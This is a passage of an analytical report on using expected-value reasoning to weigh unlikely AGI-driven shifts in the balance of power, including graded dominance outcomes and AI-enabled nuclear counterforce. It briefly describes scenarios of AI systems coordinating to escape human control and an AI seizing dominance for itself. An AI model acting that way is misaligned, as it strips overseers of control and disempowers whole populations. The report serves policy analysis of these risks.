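# Expected-value reasoning about unlikely but very large shifts in the global balance of power

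## The problem: small probability, very large stakes, no agreed estimate

Expected-value reasoning is a method for deciding how much effort an uncertain event deserves. The reasoner multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and compares the totals with and without some action. Insurers do this for house fires, using records of many past fires. Strategists and governments have tried to apply the same method to shifts in power that would let some states or groups dominate others. A technology that let one country disarm another's nuclear forces would cause such a shift, and so would a lead in artificial intelligence that rivals never closed. Neither has happened, and experts disagree about how likely they are.

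The balance of power is the distribution among states of the military, economic and political means to coerce or resist one another. It changes constantly as economies grow at different rates, armies modernise and alliances weaken, but rivals usually have years to respond. In this report, a shift is large if it removes rivals' ability to respond, so that some states can coerce others that can no longer effectively resist.

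### Two ways the balance could tip

Most of the current argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. In a February 2025 paper, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a US research organisation, sorted the dangers into five problems. Mitre presented the list to a US Senate subcommittee a month later, in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). Two of the five problems directly concern the balance of power.

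One is the sudden "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the victim has no working cyberforces left to strike back with. The phrase echoes Cold War talk of a nuclear attack that destroys the other side's weapons before they leave the ground. What makes such a weapon decisive is the missing reply. States put up with dangerous neighbours partly because they can hurt them in return, and a weapon that removes the return blow removes the restraint along with it. (Whether AI could do this to nuclear forces is a harder question, since an attacker would first have to find the submarines and mobile launchers.)

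No such weapon exists, as Mitre conceded in a June 2025 talk under the same title, summarised by SMA (2025), a US defence research programme. In 2026, the Atlantic Council commentary *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning* treated Anthropic's Mythos model as a glimpse of a world in which the advantage goes to whoever harnesses AI first. According to the reports it cites, Mythos could find and exploit thousands of previously unknown software flaws without human help, and Anthropic was restricting who could use it. That capability is a real step towards Mitre's example but still falls far short of it, because breaking into many systems does not amount to disabling every means of cyber retaliation at once and without warning. The commentary also reports a US official's remark that OpenAI and Google were not far behind, which counts against expecting the first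 mover to stay well ahead.

Mitre's other route, a "systemic shift", is slower. AGI changes all the ingredients of national power, and the states that absorb it best pull ahead. His three military examples are the contest between hiding forces and finding them, the choice between a few precise weapons and many cheap ones, and the choice between central and dispersed command. If AI made finding much easier than hiding, a country that had spent decades and fortunes on concealment would lose some of its advantage without any fighting. Drawing on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's work on military innovation, Mitre adds that adopting a new technology has historically mattered more than inventing it.

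This cuts against the picture of a finishing line that one country crosses first. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a Washington think tank, makes the same point about the United States and China: building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because the owner would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, at a cost that beat the alternatives. Sometimes, CNAS adds, the conversion might not work at all. It lists five mechanisms by which AGI could move the balance:

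- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- control over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale loss of control over the AI itself
- political effects further downstream

Only the military mechanism looks much like a wonder weapon. "AGI shifts the balance of power" therefore covers several threats, each with its own probability. A measure that works against a surprise cyber strike may do nothing about a rival that adopts AI faster in its factories and ministries.

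The remaining three problems on Mitre's list are nonexperts who use AGI as a "malicious mentor" in building dangerous weapons, AI systems that act on the world stage outside human control, and instability. On instability, Mitre argues that states' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology itself, because a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead may act before the lead exists. Such expectations could start a war even if the wonder weapon never arrives. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise trace the dangers of an all-out race to the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage".

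### Plausible, without a forecast

Mitre told the senators that AGI was plausible and its consequences profound enough to plan for. He said its pace and the shape of the world after it were uncertain and hotly debated, and he offered no date or percentage. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd accept AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities as a "technically credible possibility" because they think it would be more dangerous to wrongly assume the opposite, which would leave the United States with no ideas if AGI arrived.

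Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, base the case for this stance partly on the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which wrecked an American president's plans. They argue that officials could see many of the underlying forces in advance but still failed to plan for the worst form those forces might take. The examples are well chosen, but they are all threats that came true. A fair test would also count the foreseeable disasters that never happened and what governments spent preparing for them.

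Other analysts avoid making an unconditional forecast. CNAS starts from a hypothetical world in which AGI is imminent or already exists. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, writes that AI that surpasses humans in every field could be three to five years away if models keep improving predictably as developers add data and computing power, but that this is "not a given".

A "plausible" outcome is enough to justify cheap preparations, even without a probability estimate. In the recorded version of his testimony, Mitre recommended that the government keep abreast of the technology, experiment with military uses, and draw up plans for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. Someone who wants to spend hundreds of billions or risk a war needs a stronger argument, because "plausible" covers everything from one chance in three to one in ten thousand. People use expected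 value to try to make that argument.

### Expected value and the break-even reduction

Suppose an action can lead to several outcomes, worth v₁, v₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. Its expected value is

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

For a single threat, where the alternative is that nothing happens, the sum reduces to the probability of the threat times the loss it would cause.

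In an invented example, a country would lose 100 units from a shift in the balance of power, and its government can buy a measure for 0.5 units that halves the probability of the shift. If that probability is 2%, the measure cuts the expected loss from 2 units to 1, which is more than it costs, so it is worth buying. If the probability is 0.02%, the expected loss falls only from 0.02 units to 0.01, and the measure is not worth its cost.

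If L is the loss, C the cost of the measure, and Δp the cut in probability, the measure is worthwhile when Δp × L is greater than C, or equivalently when Δp is greater than C/L. That ratio is the break-even reduction, the smallest cut in a threat's probability that justifies a measure's cost. Here it is 0.5 divided by 100, or half a percentage point.

The formula does not include the probability of the threat. That probability matters only because it limits how much a measure can reduce the risk, and because people often describe a measure's effect as a proportion ("this would halve the risk"). The table below adds two more hypothetical cases to show how poor a guide the probability can be to the decision.

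| Probability before | Probability after | Cut (percentage points) | Loss avoided (units) | Gain after cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.49 |
| 40% | 39.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.2 |

The 40% threat is by far the most alarming of the four, but the measure against it is a waste of money because it barely reduces the danger. The measure against the 0.8% threat is worth buying, even though that threat sounds minor. Arguments about AGI often stall on how likely it is, when the spending decision depends on how much less likely a measure would make it. Some disagreements about probability also don't affect the decision. A measure that halves the threat breaks even when the threat starts at 1%, so two officials who put it at 2% and 30% should both vote for the measure, while two who put it at 2% and 0.5%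 should vote differently.

The shortcut assumes that the measure changes only one probability, which is rarely safe in a contest between armed states. In his June 2025 talk, Mitre stressed that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. Suppose the measure cuts the chance of a rival's wonder weapon by 1 percentage point but raises the chance of an equally damaging war by 0.6 points. The net cut is 0.4 points, just under the break-even line, so a measure that looked well worth taking would bring a small expected loss.

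### Where the probabilities come from

An expected-value calculation treats a 2% probability the same whether it comes from an actuary's data or a colonel's judgment. Economists have been uneasy about this for a century. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases where the spread of outcomes across a group of similar instances is known, from calculation or past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is too nearly unique.

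Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, drew a similar line. He did not count roulette as uncertain, and he considered the weather only moderately so. His examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time, for which he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". War came two and a half years later, but that doesn't show that anyone in 1937 could have calculated its odds.

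Keynes and Knight both noticed that people reason as if they had probabilities even when they don't know them. Keynes observed that the need to act makes us behave as if we had a list of advantages and disadvantages, "each multiplied by its appropriate probability", ready to be added up. This is an expected-value calculation, and Keynes was describing it as a habit that hides our ignorance. Knight wrote that a person expresses an opinion as so many successes in so many trials, then treats it like any other odds. The result is now called a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses a person's degree of belief. It can be careful or careless, and two well-informed people can hold very different ones without either making an arithmetic error.

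Knight thought that in an isolated decision it made no practical difference whether the uncertainty was measurable. But he doubted that sensible people treat many decisions as isolated, since a loss in one may be offset by a gain in another. He made an exception for decisions that put someone's whole fortune, or life, at stake. A country facing the permanent loss of its ability to resist a rival is in a similar position. It can't rely on later gains to offset that loss, so one of the usual reasons for trusting an average is missing.

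Since then, policy analysts have widened the problem beyond missing probabilities. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies the term "deep uncertainty" to situations in which experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. AGI meets all three conditions. Analysts disagree about the model, specifically whether power would come from a sudden strike or from slow adoption. They have no common probability for either route, and Washington and Beijing would disagree about whether many of the outcomes are good or bad. Some specialists respond as Lempert, Popper and Bankes do in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by looking for near-term actions that hold up across a vast range of plausible futures instead of trying to predict which future will come.

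### What makes this case so hard

Many decisions based on subjective probabilities turn out reasonably well. Decisions about large shifts in the balance of power are harder than most because they combine three difficulties: there is no close precedent, there is no expert consensus, and the stakes are large enough to dominate the expected-value calculation.

An estimate normally starts from a reference class, the set of past cases that supplies a base rate. No state has ever built AGI or used software to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Analysts can instead use the arrival of nuclear weapons or industrialisation as a comparison, but each gives a different base rate, so the estimate depends mostly on which one they choose.

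Experts disagree too, so a government can't get an estimate simply by asking them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (July 2026) surveyed more than 350 people with knowledge of foreign policy, AI, security, governance and law. Asked about 2035, 46% expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to stay with two or three actors, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Most answers were towards the two ends of the scale, with only 10% near the middle, so an average would describe a future that few of the respondents expect. Experts also disagree about what the danger is. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers in which specialists discuss, among other things, whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive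 capabilities into more hands.

The size of the stakes is the biggest problem for the calculation. If the loss in the invented example is raised from 100 units to 100,000, on the grounds that the shift would be permanent, the break-even reduction in probability drops from half a percentage point to five in a million. Against a 0.02% threat, the measure was a waste of money. It now saves an expected 10 units for a price of half a unit, although nobody has learned anything new about the threat. No intelligence agency can tell whether a policy cuts a danger by five in a million or does nothing to it. Nor can anyone rule out that the policy raises the danger by the same amount, in which case the same calculation would show an expected loss.

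## How large the shift would be, and for whom

The invented example gave "a shift in the balance of power" a single loss of 100 units, but the phrase covers everything from a few years of better drones to a world with one government. A stronger term, "decisive strategic advantage", means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment objected on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this term also covers many different things. To put a value on a shift, an analyst has to ask what the leading state could do, to whom, and for how long.

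### Four sizes of shift

The smallest shift is a temporary edge, in which one side fights better until the other copies or counters its methods. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the Perry World House collection, points out that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russian advances. He expects early users of AGI on the battlefield to be able to seize or hold marginal territory in the same way, and sees little new in that. The loss falls mainly on whoever is at war at the time. The edge is reversible, though the loss of lives and territory may not be.

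Under regional dominance, a state can impose its will on its neighbours and keep outsiders from interfering. Fearon's closest example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the western Pacific, with AGI improving the targeting. The neighbours would bear most of the loss, and allies elsewhere would learn that American protection is worth less than they thought. Such dominance could last for decades, but powerful states would remain outside the region and could rebuild their position, though only with great sacrifice.

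The ability to disarm a nuclear rival is worse, because it removes the rival's second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. How long the rival would stay disarmed depends on the method. Fearon notes that a cyberattack on command networks would disable them only for a while, so the attacker would have to follow it with physical strikes or overthrow the rival's government. Replacing destroyed weapons could take much longer.

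Disarmament can also be partial, and Winter-Levy described a dispute over how much that achieves. Academics mostly think that destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little, because the other 10% would still devastate the attacker. The "damage limitation" school, which has long shaped US policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. An analyst who sides with the academics should value partial disarmament much less than one who sides with the damage limitation school.

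The largest shift would be to lasting global dominance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "singleton", a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Everyone outside the ruling group could lose, including people not yet born, and reversing the shift would probably require the rulers to fall out with one another or give up power voluntarily.

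Duration accounts for much of the difference between these outcomes. Suppose domination does a country 2 units of harm a year. Four years of it would do 8 units. If the country has a 10% chance of escape each year, domination lasts ten years on average and does 20 units of harm. If the yearly chance is 1%, it lasts a hundred years on average and does 200. This tenfold difference comes from the escape rate, which nobody has measured.

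People have misjudged the length of a lead before. In 1949, a US intelligence report estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The American monopoly had lasted four years, about half as long as the report's best guess implied. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* adds that the test surprised even the people who had predicted the date roughly correctly.

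### One country's gain

The same outcome can be a gain for one country and a loss for another. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* with eight futures, which they wrote at RAND and revised after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They chose the futures for impact, not likelihood, and say that the futures are not predictions. The futures differ in how many actors lead the development of AGI and in who gains power from it. In the table, the entries for the two futures in which development halts follow from the descriptions of those futures.

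| Future | What happens | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries build AGI; the US and its allies adopt it faster and restrict rivals' access to chips | Gains | Loses |
| Cold War 2 | Two rough equals build and militarise AGI | Loses its edge | Gains |
| The Wild Frontier | Cheap AGI spreads to companies, criminals and radicals | Loses | Loses |
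| The Corked Bottle | An accident leads to a treaty, and both powers quietly cheat | Little change, high tension | Little change, high tension |
| The New '90s | US firms and the US government pull more than a year ahead | Gains | Loses |
| Authoritarian Advantage | AGI suits centralised rule, and Chinese influence spreads | Loses | Gains |
| The AGI Coup | AI systems coordinate and escape human control | Loses | Loses |
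| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China fears permanent decline and takes steps that could lead to war | Loses | Loses |

One power gains and the other loses in only four of the eight futures. That doesn't make such an outcome 50% likely, because the researchers chose which futures to list. Pavel and colleagues report that their interviewees generally disliked thinking of the outcome as America "winning" or "losing". The table shows why, since the United States and China both do badly in three of the futures, and a planner who scores only the contest between them would leave those out.

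The futures are also milder than "dominance" suggests. In The New '90s, other countries trail by more than a year in building AGI and by several years in putting it to use. Pavel and colleagues compare this with America's position after the Cold War and with Britain's early lead in the industrial revolution. Britain's lead gave it global power for generations, but other countries eventually industrialised.

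The table has no column for third countries. In Cold War 2, both powers try to lock other nations into using their AGI, so countries such as Brazil or Kenya could lose bargaining power whichever side came out ahead. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the United States and its adversaries could all gain at the expense of everyone else, but they include this possibility in their other categories.

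Citizens of the winning state may lose as well. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk of "snap coups", in which the small group controlling a very powerful AI uses it against its own country's institutions. The state could also lose control of the AI altogether, and might then gain nothing from winning the race. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* stresses that nuclear weapons need human operators, whereas a superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans in nearly every field) would act by itself.

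War, tyranny and loss of control are bad for nearly everyone, but governments may still disagree about how bad they are relative to a rival's victory. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* judges that if the United States built a superintelligence that escaped control and disempowered both countries, China would be no better off than under American dominance. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese planner values both outcomes at −100, while an American planner values American dominance at +50 and loss of control at −100. Safety research that moves 10 percentage points of probability from loss of control to American dominance is then worth 15 units to the American planner and nothing to the Chinese planner.

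The equal scores are hard to defend if loss of control might mean extinction. If the Chinese planner lowers the score for that outcome to −300, the same American research is worth 20 units to China. Whether the two governments share an interest in AI safety depends partly on how they rank disasters, which forecasting cannot settle.

### How an AI lead could become decisive

Amadori and colleagues reconstruct the argument for a decisive advantage from its supporters' statements and call it the "dominance doctrine". The argument begins with AI taking over the research that produces better AI. Progress would then no longer depend on the supply of human experts, and AI might also help overcome shortages of chips or electricity. The leader would have the best AI and therefore the best researchers, so its lead would grow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay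 series *Situational Awareness* that AI could go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in a few months.

The argument depends on acceleration as well as a head start. Suppose AI capability doubles every year. A country six months behind has about 71% of the leader's capability, and that proportion stays constant. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same delay leaves it with less than 2%. Even then, the follower would reach the leader's present level six months later, so the leader has to act on its advantage during those months.

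Supporters expect the leader to use advanced AI to develop weapons, including drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. By using these weapons, or merely threatening to, the leader could shut down every other advanced AI programme. This would matter most for the size of the shift, because it would stop rivals from catching up and so could make a short lead permanent.

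Some supporters hope to avoid using force. Aschenbrenner proposes that once the United States is clearly winning, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on the spread of the technology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of democracies turning their AI superiority into a durable advantage, an "eternal 1991". A Chinese official might read that phrase as describing a lasting defeat for China.

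The argument is coherent, but much of the support for it consists of forecasts by people who run AI companies or have worked at them. For example, Amadori and colleagues include a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The close race reported in the Atlantic Council's 2026 commentary is some evidence against that prediction, but the prediction was about later generations of models and could still come true.

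### From technical to political supremacy

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some prominent people wanted to make that superiority permanent. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of a chapter in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the philosopher Bertrand Russell (at times) and the mathematician John von Neumann among those who favoured a preventive nuclear war. The Baruch Plan of 1946 instead proposed an international agency to control atomic weapons, with no Security Council veto over penalties for violators. Stalin expected the West to outvote him, and the plan collapsed. In 1948, while the United States still had its monopoly, he blockaded West Berlin.

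Winter-Levy attributes American restraint to leaders' belief that the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear attack and to their wish to avoid another war or the role of aggressor. Another, more mundane explanation is that a preventive war might have failed, because the American arsenal was small and the Soviet army was large. If so, the nuclear monopoly was closer to a temporary edge than to a decisive advantage, and it is weaker evidence of what a state with a decisive advantage would do.

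A contributor to the online discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that whether a weapon is decisive depends on its holder's values, since a weapon that wins only by killing millions of people is useless to a government that won't kill them.

Bostrom replies, in Dialogue Review's summary, that the restraints of the 1940s might not apply again. States rarely bet everything they have on a chance of gaining more, but an AI might. Human coalitions have to worry about internal splits, which a single AI would not. And the loss of life and money could vanish if a technology disarmed every other country without hurting anyone. Only the last of these points clearly applies to a government using AI as a tool. The other two concern an AI that acts for itself, in which case the government has already lost. A bloodless weapon is still a serious worry, because it removes the main moral and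 political objection to a first strike.

Vietnam and Afghanistan are the usual evidence that superior technology doesn't bring political control. Winter-Levy cites both as clear American defeats despite unquestionable technological dominance. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, makes the same point about Afghanistan and Iraq, where something other than a lack of military capacity stopped the United States from installing the kind of government it wanted. He doubts that AI-written propaganda would solve the problem, because people who suspect that friendly messages come from an enemy's AI may resist harder.

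These cases show how hard it is to govern a hostile population. They are less relevant to the dominance doctrine, whose supporters need only to disarm rivals and close their AI programmes. The invasion of Iraq destroyed Saddam Hussein's regime, even though American plans later failed. Other governments that fear being overthrown would likewise lose power well before an occupier found that it couldn't run the country.

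North Korea is a better test, because there the stronger side has failed to achieve even limited aims. Winter-Levy puts the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea at a thousandfold, yet they have little ability to make Pyongyang give way on things it cares about. Fearon's explanation is that nuclear weapons turn a conflict from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins even if it cares less, into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un would accept more risk to survive than the Americans would to remove him. By this logic, even enormous AI-driven growth would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed one.

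Deterrence like North Korea's works only while the weaker side can still retaliate. An AI lead would therefore give a limited advantage over nuclear states unless AI removed their ability to retaliate. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would not have this protection.

Weisiger argues that AGI's intelligence and speed would also give its owner less of an advantage than expected in ordinary combat. Even clever generals have to gamble, and an AGI could at best pick the best gamble available. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 relied on deception, and the attacking army could have been cut off if the Allies had understood the plan sooner. Weisiger adds that no amount of intelligence would reliably get an attacker into a computer with no connection to outside networks, or let it pass freely through well-prepared defences.

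Speed would help an AGI-equipped army, for instance by letting drone swarms overwhelm local defences, but enemies adapt. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jammers and plain netting. Any system that gave one side an advantage would become the other's main target, so the army would need constant replacements, and its factories would limit what it could do. Weisiger expects large gains against backward armies and smaller ones against advanced armies that already use AI short of AGI. He thinks a reliable nuclear monopoly is highly unlikely, and that even this might not help a country win everyday disputes, since nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without the bomb.

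Most of this depends on the enemy having time to adapt, and the critics acknowledge that it might not. Winter-Levy said the key question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can respond. Rivals would see a build-up of sensors and interceptors, but they might not notice a state getting better at analysing intelligence it already collects. Lalwani agreed that very rapid progress could change the calculation, though Winter-Levy expects military use to lag behind the technology because of testing, doctrine and leaders' caution. He also conceded that new forms of coercion could emerge that bypass nuclear weapons, but pointed out that sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns have a poor record against nuclear-armed states.

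Neither side has a close precedent for an opponent that improves within weeks. The historical cases make it unreasonable to assume that a technical lead automatically becomes lasting political control, but they can't rule out such control if the lead grows faster than others can react.

### Splitting "dominance" into grades

The disagreement affects the calculation because a rival's lead could end in any of the four grades of shift. Suppose an official gives a rival a 20% chance of gaining a clear lead in AGI. If the official treats every such lead as total domination, with a loss of 100 units, the expected loss is 20 units. The table splits the same 20% into grades. The numbers are invented, and each row counts only the highest grade that the rival reaches.

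| Result of the rival's lead | Probability | Loss (units) | Expected loss (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary edge | 14% | 1 | 0.14 |
| Regional dominance | 4.5% | 10 | 0.45 |
| Ability to disarm a nuclear rival | 1.2% | 40 | 0.48 |
| Lasting global dominance | 0.3% | 100 | 0.30 |
| Total | 20% | | 1.37 |

The expected loss falls from 20 units to 1.37, although the chance of a rival lead hasn't changed. A measure that halves that chance would save 10 units under the crude estimate, which considers only "dominance", and about 0.7 under the graded estimate from the table. If the measure itself imposes a loss of 5 units, it looks worthwhile only under the crude estimate.

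Splitting can also raise an estimate. A sceptic who counts only lasting global dominance, because they see everything else as "normal competition", gets 0.3 units and misses more than three-quarters of the expected loss. The two middle rows account for over two-thirds of the total but get less attention than world domination or better drones.

Grading the outcomes also captures the benefit of measures that a win-or-lose calculation misses. Suppose a country protects its nuclear forces so well that a rival's lead can bring regional dominance at most. The chance of a rival lead is still 20%, so the win-or-lose calculation still gives an expected loss of 20 units, and the protection appears worthless. In the graded calculation, the protection reduces the expected loss by 0.63 units, nearly as much as halving the chance of the lead would.

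The expected loss depends heavily on the bottom row. If the official sets the loss from lasting global dominance at 1,000 units instead of 100, that row contributes 3 units and the total rises to 4.07. Nearly three-quarters of the expected loss then comes from an outcome with a probability of 0.3%, and the probability and loss assigned to that outcome are the hardest in the table to defend.

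## Estimating the probability step by step: AI and nuclear retaliation

The graded table used an invented 1.2% chance that a rival would gain the ability to disarm a nuclear power. To estimate this probability, an analyst can start from a threat model, which states who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with what result. The analyst then gives each step a probability and multiplies them. Published work on AI and nuclear weapons is detailed enough to try this, and how the analyst multiplies matters as much as anything about submarines or missiles.

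### Three routes and six requirements

Suppose the harm is that AI lets one state remove another's second-strike capability. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could do this in broadly three ways. It could find and destroy the whole arsenal at once, in a "splendid first strike". It could disable the networks that carry launch orders from leaders to the forces. Or it could build missile defences so good that the rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

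*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) divides the problem into six requirements that an attacker has to meet at the same time. Govind Pimpale, who studies AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a large AI lead could make such an attack a realistic possibility by the mid-2030s.

| Requirement | Why it has been out of reach | What Pimpale thinks an AI lead could change |
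|---|---|---|
| Suppress "launch on warning" | The rival may fire back before the attacking warheads land | Faster weapons, and cyberattacks that confuse or delay the warning |
| Find and destroy submarines | They are extremely stealthy | Affordable surveillance from space and by underwater drones |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | They disperse in a crisis and keep moving | The same satellites could track them |
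| Destroy all silos | Each needs almost a direct hit | More accurate missiles |
| Intercept surviving missiles | Interceptors cost more than missiles | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Fallout could kill tens of millions | Smaller warheads and far fewer deaths |

Pimpale expects the biggest changes in finding submarines, intercepting missiles and overcoming the taboo. The AI doesn't have to be superintelligent. His longer version of the argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, assumes only that AI automates most programming and routine office work, and that either the United States or China is well ahead. He thinks no other country could plausibly attempt a counterforce strike.

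### The cost argument

Pimpale argues that none of the six requirements is physically impossible and that the obstacle has been cost. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, a Cold War measure of how much one side must spend to counter a weapon that the other side adds. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a country that tries to shield itself runs out of money first. If AI cut the price of its interceptors to $100,000 while a rival without comparable AI still paid $1 million per missile, defending would cost less than attacking.

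That example needs a hundredfold fall in price. Elsewhere in the article, Pimpale suggests savings of about tenfold, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million and leave the two sides level. (The longer version speaks of "orders of magnitude".)

Even a tenfold fall in costs is a lot to expect. Pimpale's evidence comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, and administration, law, finance and sales take another 21–22%. He regards most of this as intellectual work that AI could do. But if AI did all of it for free, the other 31–51% of spending would remain, so total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, the companies would also have to cut the cost of producing and launching the hardware by two-thirds to four-fifths.

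Pimpale thinks hardware will get cheaper too, because the price of many components mostly reflects research and testing spread over a few units. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. He expects larger savings on defence contracts, where compliance paperwork and security clearances push up the price. All this is plausible for star trackers but less convincing for propellant and test facilities, which Pimpale lists among the research costs and which AI can't supply for free.

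Missile defence would also require a very large number of interceptors. Pimpale counts 44 US interceptors for defence against long-range missiles, each with 55% accuracy, and his scheme would put about 100,000 into orbit. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors in space, because the defender doesn't know where the launch will come from and has to cover the whole planet. Winter-Levy mentions a price of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might block North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's. A tenfold saving would reduce that to $350 billion, which a superpower could afford, but the system still wouldn't block Russia's arsenal.

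The price comparison also assumes that the rival responds by building more missiles. It could add decoys instead, and Winter-Levy points out that these often cost much less than the interceptors fired at them.

### Oceans, decoys and plans nobody can test

Submarines are probably the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Winter-Levy adds that the oceans are getting noisier and submarines quieter, so much so that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has heard the other. Pimpale suggests searching from space, using radar to spot their surface wakes and lasers to look into the water. He concedes that the wakes show only in certain conditions, the lasers need clear weather, and satellites would give only temporary sightings. Underwater drones would then have to track the submarines.

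Winter-Levy doubts that drones and sensors could find all of a rival's missile submarines. The attacker would need a huge number of drones, and most drones have little endurance and limited means of communicating covertly. Some of the sensors would also have to go in waters where the rival could sabotage them. He cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could still lose its cities.

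Rivals would take countermeasures too, many of them crude. They can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. In the Perry World House collection, Fearon relays a suggestion that countries worried about transparent oceans could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences can't stop, and Fearon thinks American missile defence helped prompt it.

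Disabling the command networks might not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case a nuclear strike destroys the country. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leadership was gone.

An attacker would also have to get all this right without a full rehearsal. Fearon describes a first strike as thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test together in the real world. If a plan has 1,000 parts that must all work, and each works 99.9% of the time, the whole plan works only 37% of the time. Cyberattacks have the same problem, Winter-Levy says, because a trial run on the rival's actual network might look like the start of a war, and a copy of that network is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of it.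 Redundancy could allow the plan to survive some failures, but the attacker couldn't be sure how many.

Fearon thinks a premeditated attack is unlikely because even a strike with a good chance of working could look too dangerous to attempt if nobody could verify the odds beforehand. He worries more about mutual fear in a crisis, a danger that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also describes.

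According to Fearon, Edward Geist of RAND makes the bolder claim that combining the sensor data for a splendid first strike may be computationally intractable, however good the computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Intractability results usually concern exact answers to the hardest versions of a problem, and an attacker with strong missile defences might manage with an approximate answer.

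Finally, institutions are slow. Andrew Fishberg, an MIT researcher writing in the CSIS collection *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), explains that good average performance isn't enough for nuclear command systems, whose operators need assurances about the worst case. Lalwani asks how a president would react to being told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Most presidents would presumably want to know how anyone had checked. This need for assurance makes an attack within weeks of a breakthrough hard to believe, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt an attack five years later.

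### Which side would be faster

Most of these objections hold only if the rival can adapt in time, which was Winter-Levy's key question about AI leads in general. The published timescales show that the margin could be narrow.

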